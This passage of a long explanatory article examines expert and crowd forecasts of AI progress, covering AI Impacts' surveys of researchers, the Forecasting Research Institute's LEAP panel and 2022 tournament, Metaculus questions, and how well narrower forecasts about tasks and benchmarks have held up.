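AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 replies. All of the respondents answered before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out, so the 2042 median can't reflect reactions to them.

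The median year for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, with 13 of those years coming between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in that interval. The FAOL median moved 28 years later and then 66 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the changes between 2022 and 2023 among people who answered the fixed-probability version, and found both too large to be explained by chance. They had also added four venues in 2023, but respondents who published at the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample.

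Over the same interval, respondents moved their dates for 32 narrower tasks earlier by only one year on average. Researchers may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of particular problems. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the date for a task expected within ten years can't move earlier by as many years as the date for an event expected in 38.

Researchers disagree widely about the timing of HLMI, which a single median year does not show. In 2023, the fixed-probability group estimated how long it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50 percent, and the middle 70 percent of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Many respondents seem unaware of how widely their views differ. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and 44 percent answered "Not much."

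The narrow band around the average curve in the published charts can mislead readers about how much individual forecasts differ. The band shows how precisely the organisers estimated the average, and it narrowed in 2023 because more people answered. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

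The two versions of the timing questions produced different forecasts when they should have produced the same one. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" in one version and "50 percent" in the other. The people who gave years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, which produces the published forecast of 2047.

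Adamczewski lists the typical answers before any curve fitting. These are the medians for 2023:

| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

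People who gave probabilities expected later dates for both events, but the difference between the table's two columns is much larger. The typical person in the HLMI group was 90 percent sure that machines would be able to do every task within 50 years, while the typical person in the FAOL group thought it would take 40 years to reach even a 10 percent chance that machines could do every job.

### Why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI

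The gap between HLMI and FAOL has been more than fifty years in every round. It appears in the raw answers and in both versions of the questions, so the gamma curves didn't create it. Respondents received one question or the other at random, so differences between the groups can't explain it either. The cause must be what they read or how they understood it.

The small difference between the two definitions makes the gap more puzzling. Some tasks may belong to no occupation, so on a literal reading FAOL should arrive at the same time as HLMI or slightly earlier. The HLMI question covers every task, including deciding what needs doing next, so it already includes the judgment that might seem to make a nurse's or manager's job more than a list of tasks.

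The FAOL group may have added decades for adoption, although they were told to consider only feasibility. Their other answers suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. They also estimated when the job of retail salesperson would become fully automatable, under the same definition. In the fixed-year version, their median answer was a 50 percent chance within 20 years. If they had been adding decades for adoption to every occupation, they would probably have given a later date for this job too.

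The table of results gives another reason for doubt. As HLMI came closer, the gap between it and FAOL fell from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, whereas a fixed delay for adoption would have kept the gap about the same. The ratio stayed roughly constant, with FAOL between 3.7 and 4.1 times as far from the survey year as HLMI in each of the last three rounds.

Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. To test whether this difference could explain the gap, suppose that the two questions describe the same event and that a disruption would prevent it entirely. When Adamczewski reran the original method, FAOL reached 20 percent in 2051, by which time HLMI had passed 50 percent. If *d* is the chance of a disruption, then 0.5 × (1 − *d*) = 0.2, so *d* is 0.6. The researchers would need to see at least a 60 percent chance that a catastrophe will halt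 their field by mid-century. They may have some fear of this, but it would have to be very strong to explain most of the gap.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people think of physical work when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks. The wording doesn't support this either, because "every task" includes physical tasks such as laying bricks. When they asked the FAOL group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, but most jobs in the top two categories involve little manual skill. If respondents had been thinking mainly of the limits of robots, we would expect them to have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing.

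The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before answering the main question, people in the FAOL group estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named one of the last jobs they expected to be automated and estimated a date for that too. This gave them a hard case to consider, and they could not give an earlier date for all occupations than for that job without contradicting themselves. The HLMI question also depends on the hardest case, but people in the HLMI group were not asked to think of one. They may have pictured a very capable machine and estimated when it would exist.

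If this is right, we still don't know which group gave the better answer. Thinking about the hardest job may have corrected a careless reading of "every", in which case the HLMI dates are too early. Or it may have made a single obstacle so vivid that respondents overestimated how long it would last. AI Impacts could test whether the order matters by asking a random half of the HLMI group to name and date the last task before they answer, and letting half of the FAOL group skip the questions about particular jobs.

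In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Someone who said a third, after ten years in the area, would expect the rest to take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The projection assumes a constant pace, however, and because it concerns one area at a time, it leaves out the areas that will take longest, a weakness the HLMI answers may share.

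### Choosing a headline figure

Most writers avoid the puzzle by quoting only one of the two results. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, one gave both forecasts, and the rest gave neither. In 2022, AI Impacts also reported only the HLMI forecast, which was 37 years. In its announcement, which appears in the Effective Altruism Forum post *2022 ai expert survey results*, the group admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL.

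Adamczewski instead treats the questions as two wordings of one question and gives them equal weight. He also takes the median of the individual curves at each date, whereas Grace and colleagues take the mean. He has very little confidence that the median is better. His combined forecast gives automation of all tasks or occupations a 20 percent chance of being feasible by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. AI Impacts published his analysis and recommended it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

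Pooling makes it harder for writers to choose whichever date suits them, but 2073 is a compromise between two groups that gave very different answers, and perhaps few people in either group believe it. Adamczewski found that opinions about FAOL for 2100 cluster near zero and near 100 percent, and he concedes that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". His advice to report at least two points on the curve, along with the range of opinion, is therefore more useful than his median. The middle half of respondents gave chances between 1 and 60 percent for 2048, and between 25 and 100 percent for 2103.

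These are also among the few survey results that cover the whole century. On the original method, the probability of HLMI reaches 80 percent only around 2110, so the average respondent leaves a substantial chance that in 2100 machines will still be unable to do everything people can do. The probability of FAOL does not reach 80 percent until 2843. That date is not credible as a forecast, but it shows how much probability the FAOL group placed beyond any normal planning horizon.

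### Who answers, and who is missing

About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and 90 percent did not in 2024. If the people who answered expect HLMI sooner than those who didn't, the published median is too early. In 2023, the 15 percent who answered gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. If the rest would have given it 30 percent on average, the figure for everyone would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30 = 33 percent.

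Grace and colleagues reply that 15 percent is normal for a survey of this size. In an analysis of 199 surveys that they cite, the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10 percent. They kept the invitation vague about its subject to avoid attracting people with strong views about the future of AI. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, and they found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much.

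A normal response rate does not make a sample representative, so the first reply is weak. The low share of enthusiasts is better evidence, since it makes it unlikely that people with a cause to promote dominated the survey. But among researchers of the same age and country, the more hopeful ones may still have been more likely to answer. Ruling this out would require knowing what the researchers who did not answer think.

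A vague invitation also can't correct for bias in who becomes an AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of the field may overrepresent people who are optimistic about its potential. In 2023, respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so the median also depends partly on which countries' researchers publish at the chosen venues.

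According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think they probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than the people at the companies. A survey with more company researchers would therefore probably give an earlier median, though 25 interviews are too few to show how much earlier. That median would not necessarily be more accurate. Company researchers see unpublished results, but many also own shares in their employers, and people who doubt that AGI is near are less likely to join a company that is trying to build it.

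Better sampling would not make the respondents good forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the AI experts they surveyed may have no special skill at forecasting. They hope that an average of many rough guesses may still be fairly accurate, as it has been in other contexts. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. If a question's wording pushes everyone in the same direction, a larger sample just measures the biased answer more precisely. In the 2023 data, changing the wording moved the 50 percent year by 17 years in one case and 69 in the other, while the shift in opinion after ChatGPT moved the HLMI median by 13.

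A more recent but much weaker source is an online poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in early October 2026, which the Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22 percent said AGI already exists, and another 44 percent expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a far lower bar than HLMI and requires no physical work. Just over half of the respondents thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

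## Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

AI Impacts offered its respondents the same $50 whether they thought hard or guessed, and largely different people answered in each round. Panels, tournaments and prediction platforms are meant to avoid these problems. A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes changes of mind easier to see. A tournament scores its forecasters and rewards the accurate ones. A prediction platform is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it later. Organisers of panels and tournaments often collect written reasons for the forecasts, and may compare experts with the general public and with superforecasters, who earned that label through high accuracy in earlier tournaments.

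### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It sends members five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in the first three rounds: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answered.

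Members put in more effort than most survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each round, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and good written reasons. The institute awards the accuracy prizes using proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. With the Brier score, one such rule, someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she forecasts 70 percent, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if she exaggerates and forecasts 90 percent.

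LEAP still has a problem with non-response. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists of suitable experts, only 280 (7 percent) completed a survey. Other members joined in different ways, such as through an invited expert's recommendation. Murphy and colleagues found that 28 percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, compared with 14 percent of the people invited. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18 percent of the people invited but only 8 percent of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, the main results hardly changed, but the views of those who declined remain unknown, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

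For many quantities, LEAP members give a range as well as a central estimate, so the organisers can separate two sources of spread:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

Across all such questions, each source accounts for about half of the total spread. Someone who consults a single expert therefore sees only about half of it, even if that expert is honest about her own uncertainty.

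The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, and on most questions they expected faster progress than the public did. But most experts rejected the 2026 to 2029 dates that heads of AI companies have given for human-level or superhuman AI.

### AI's importance by 2040

LEAP members also forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the American forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is one of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Each member divides 100 percent probability among the levels.

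The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. In the later round, experts on average gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance.

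An increase of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. About 15 percent of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one. The clearest shift was towards level 8, which 53 percent of the matched experts now consider the most likely level, up from 38 percent. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

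These averages treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, which is hard to justify. The levels are also loosely defined. Murphy and colleagues illustrate level 9 with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, and a panel member who pictures the printing press may choose that level more readily than one who pictures the start of farming. The comparison over time is still useful because the same people used the same scale twice, but the levels are only a rough guide to what experts expect.

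### LEAP's forecast of AGI

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. This standard is in some ways easier to meet than HLMI, because it excludes physical work and does not require the system to be cheaper than people, but it is harder in that the system has to beat very good professionals.

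Members estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median probability was 80 percent and their median year was 2050. The experts' median answers put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance on 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters' medians were 80 percent and 2047.

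It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI, because that year leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 80 percent puts it back:

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so if the probability is spread evenly between those years, the overall median is around 2057. This is 15 years later than the HLMI median of 2042 in the December 2024 AI Impacts round, even though LEAP's question leaves out physical work.

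The calculation is only approximate because it combines medians of separate answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 95, 80 and 30 percent. They put the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 90, 20 and 50 percent. The two medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are about 86, 16 and 15 percent, with a median of 16. For an accurate figure, the institute would have to multiply each member's answers before taking the median.

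### Predicting what the panel will say

LEAP asks about agreement among panellists so that the institute can score the answers by counting votes, even though people may argue for years about whether AGI exists. Critics object that forecasters are then predicting how panellists will vote rather than whether the event will happen.

The dispute began with another LEAP question, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Members estimated what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, and Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

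The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why an expert's forecast of the panel's vote can differ from her own probability for a scenario. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The institute scored this question by squared error, so her best answer is the expected share, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36 percent. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 20 percent. People with quite different beliefs about AI could therefore all answer 23 percent.

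We also can't infer those beliefs from the answers, because nobody knows how many members noticed what the question asked. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and the organisers themselves had mixed up the versions. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that can load and unload a dishwasher, which may have made fast progress seem normal.

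The institute corrected its text, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended asking about the panel, saying that they can score the answers and that they trust the group more than any one member. They also said that the error affected one question of 18 and none of their main findings. That is fair, but the question was one of the few about AI progress in general, so readers were likely to quote it. titotal suggests asking members for their own probabilities and adding questions about the panel for scoring.

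The AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes, but the answers still aren't probabilities of AGI itself. An expert who is 85 percent sure that AGI will exist before 2100 might think there is a 90 percent chance that a majority would recognise it, and a 5 percent chance that a majority would say it existed if it didn't. She should then answer 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 77 percent. For dates late in the century, she also has to imagine a panel with entirely new members.

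Scenarios are more useful when forecasters estimate the chance of an outcome under each one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Experts also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040. AI may not account for the whole difference between scenarios, since a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways too, but the answers show how much the experts think depends on AI progress over the next few years.

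### The 2022 tournament

The institute's best-known earlier project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. They worked alone and in teams, and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

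One question was when Nick Bostrom, whose early survey of AI researchers asked about HLMI, would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these median probabilities:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27–32 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 12–15 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 5 |

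The groups disagreed most about 2050. They were small, and five AI experts can't represent their field. The forecasts of LEAP's superforecasters now imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2047, so the gap seems to have closed mainly because superforecasters moved towards the experts. But the forecasters and the definition of AGI have both changed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The question's wording mattered here too. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a separate survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13 percent, and the experts' was 25 percent. The smaller tournament group of superforecasters had given a higher figure, 20.5 percent, for 2050. The survey used a more demanding definition and offered no reward for accuracy, so we can't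 tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of argument. Written reasons can help explain why people disagree without showing who is right.

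### Accuracy so far

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The groups gave the actual outcomes these probabilities:

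| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

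Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

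One LEAP forecast has already proved much too low. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest, because, as a reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems and earlier models had solved three between them.

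Respondents to a different survey forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
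| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
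| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from using a baseline for OpenAI that dated from August 2024. The more optimistic forecasters tripled that figure, but tripling a better baseline of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected far more public concern than there was. They had good data on benchmarks and much less on AI's effects in the world, which may explain why they found the effects harder to predict.

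### Metaculus

Metaculus is a platform where volunteers forecast many kinds of events. Two of its questions are among the most quoted sources for AGI dates. Both ask when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a system that meets a list of criteria.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder, two-hour conversation test that allows images and audio. That system must also answer questions in many academic fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and control a robot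 that assembles a complicated model car, but neither forecasting question requires a system that can do most jobs.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The 2022 medians come from Hadshar's comparison and the July 2026 medians from Metaculus's list of AGI questions, which showed about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. The median for general AI has come eight years closer since 2022. The median for weakly general AI is back at 2028, despite large advances in AI since 2022. The question's wording may partly explain this. The easier Turing test is modelled on the Loebner Prize, a contest that has not run since 2019, and someone has to show that one system meets every criterion. Some of the remaining delay may therefore come from a lack of testing rather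 than a lack of ability.

The range around the medians is also wide. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving before December 2027 and a 25 percent chance of arriving after December 2041. These forecasters are self-selected volunteers, so their median is not an estimate of what experts think.

### Whether short-run accuracy helps with 2050 or 2100

In the 2022 tournament, the people who forecast the past few years best disagreed about the rest of the century, so we cannot adopt their view. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

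Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how closely benchmarks track progress towards machines that can do every job, and more accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle that question.

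*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recognises that tournaments suit long-run questions badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute later looked for such substitutes with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group gave about a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics about 0.1 percent. The participants searched for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds, but they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point.

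The errors about AI are still some evidence in the experts' favour. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters on all four outcomes in the accuracy table. The unexpectedly fast improvement of language models probably explains most of these outcomes, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to four independent ones, for which multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. It's reasonable to give less weight to the superforecasters' low 2022 estimates for the next decade or so, and perhaps to raise their estimate for 2050 somewhat. The case for changing a forecast for 2100 is much weaker, since the groups already gave similar chances of AGI by then and no short-run question has tested their views of what would follow.

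More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The AI experts put the chance at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. If he has, both groups will score poorly, though the experts will score better. If he hasn't, their Brier scores on the question will be 0.0081 and 0.0001, a difference far too small to show whose forecast for 2100 deserves more trust.

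## Forecasts about specific problems compared with events

We can check some AI forecasts before 2030. A forecast of when AI will fold laundry or prove a famous theorem is narrower than a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and people can more easily agree on whether it has come true. By December 2026, events had settled a few of these narrower forecasts and provided early evidence about others.

The table draws on four sources. AI Impacts asked the researchers in its surveys when AI would be able to do each of a list of tasks, from playing computer games to writing a bestseller. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a panel of specialists for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, describes an ordinary North American city of the near future. In 2025, members of LEAP forecast several uses of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an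 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts very fast progress in biology.

| Forecast | Source and date | Expected | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game *Angry Birds* | AI Impacts, 2016 | 50% by 2019 | Late: people were still ahead in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | AI Impacts, 2016 | 50% by about 2022 | Late: robots fold clothes in demonstrations, with no confirmation of the required speed |
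| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | AI Impacts, 2016 | 50% by 2026 | Early: chatbots could do this by about 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | AI Impacts, 2016 | 50% by 2027 | Not due: driverless freight runs began on a Texas route in 2025 |
| Wire a new house | AI Impacts, 2023 | 50% by 2040 | Not due: electricians still do it |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI Impacts, 2023 | 50% by 2050 | Early, if a proof found by a person and an AI together counts |
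| Self-driving transport is commonplace | One Hundred Year Study, 2016 | By 2030 | Not due: driverless taxis serve several American cities |
| Home robots do only narrow jobs | One Hundred Year Study, 2016 | To 2030 | True so far |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | LEAP, 2025 | 20% in 2030 | Not due |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | LEAP, 2025 | 18% in 2030 | Not due: about 4% in late 2024 |
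| Adults who use AI for company every day | LEAP, 2025 | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 | Not due: 6% in 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | LEAP, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | Very probably true |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of revenue from new US drugs | LEAP, 2025 | A quarter of experts say under 10% in 2040, a quarter say over half | Not due |
| Biology makes 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Amodei, 2024 | Once "powerful AI" exists | No agreed starting date |

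A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2040, so the table can't yet show any failures for its distant dates. This would make even well-calibrated forecasters look too cautious.

### Homes, roads and offices

In 2022, no robot could fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant. Robotics companies have since shown machines folding shirts and towels, but a robot that takes several minutes to fold a shirt does not pass AI Impacts' test. One missed date does not prove that the forecasting was bad, since half of all events given a 50 percent chance of happening by a certain date should miss it.

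The One Hundred Year Study's forecast for household robots was more accurate because it was more modest. Its panel thought that special-purpose machines would deliver packages and clean offices, but that the cost of reliable mechanical parts would limit robots to narrow jobs. Few homes now have a robot that can tidy a kitchen, though robot vacuum cleaners are common. The panel was more optimistic about self-driving cars. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, first near Phoenix and later in other cities, but people still drive on the great majority of journeys.

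Permission can lag behind capability, as it has with self-driving trucks. In 2025 Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one, although Aurora maintained that its system didn't need one. AI Impacts asks only about feasibility, so the observer wouldn't count against the truck forecast, but an inability to handle bad weather, unfamiliar roads or the rest of a driver's duties would.

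LEAP's forecast of 20 percent for driverless rides could come true without much progress on those difficulties. Ride-hailing is concentrated in large cities, and a service that covered only the biggest ones could provide a fifth of all trips even if it could not handle snowy rural roads.

The forecast about work hours started from an estimate that may have been too low. Murphy and colleagues showed the panel an estimate that generative AI assisted 2 percent of US work hours, but the economists who produced it later revised it to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1. The median forecast of 18 percent for 2030 was therefore nine times the figure the panel saw, but only a little over four times the revised midpoint. The median expert gave a 75 percent chance of at least 9 percent, which is not far above the top of the revised range. If the panel had seen the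 higher estimate, its forecasts might well have been higher too.

Surveys of how many people use AI can't show whether this forecast is on course. If half of all workers use AI for a tenth of the working day, it assists only 5 percent of working hours. Checking the forecast requires repeating the original measurement.

For companionship, LEAP asked what share of adults would report using AI at least once a day for company, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. The median expert expects the share to rise from 6 to 15 percent in the five years to 2030, or about 20 percent a year, and then more slowly to 30 percent over the following decade, or about 7 percent a year. Chatbots can already hold such conversations, so the forecast depends mostly on how many people will want them and how many will admit to having them in a survey.

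### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50 percent chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years, a longer period than for any other task on the survey's list.

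OpenAI, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), claimed on 8 September that an internal system had solved a second. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* any outside force. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents working at once took 88 hours to find a flow that breaks down, a vortex that tightens and speeds up as it spirals inwards. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that several mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as subject experts, and puts the cost of the run at $10 million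 or more.

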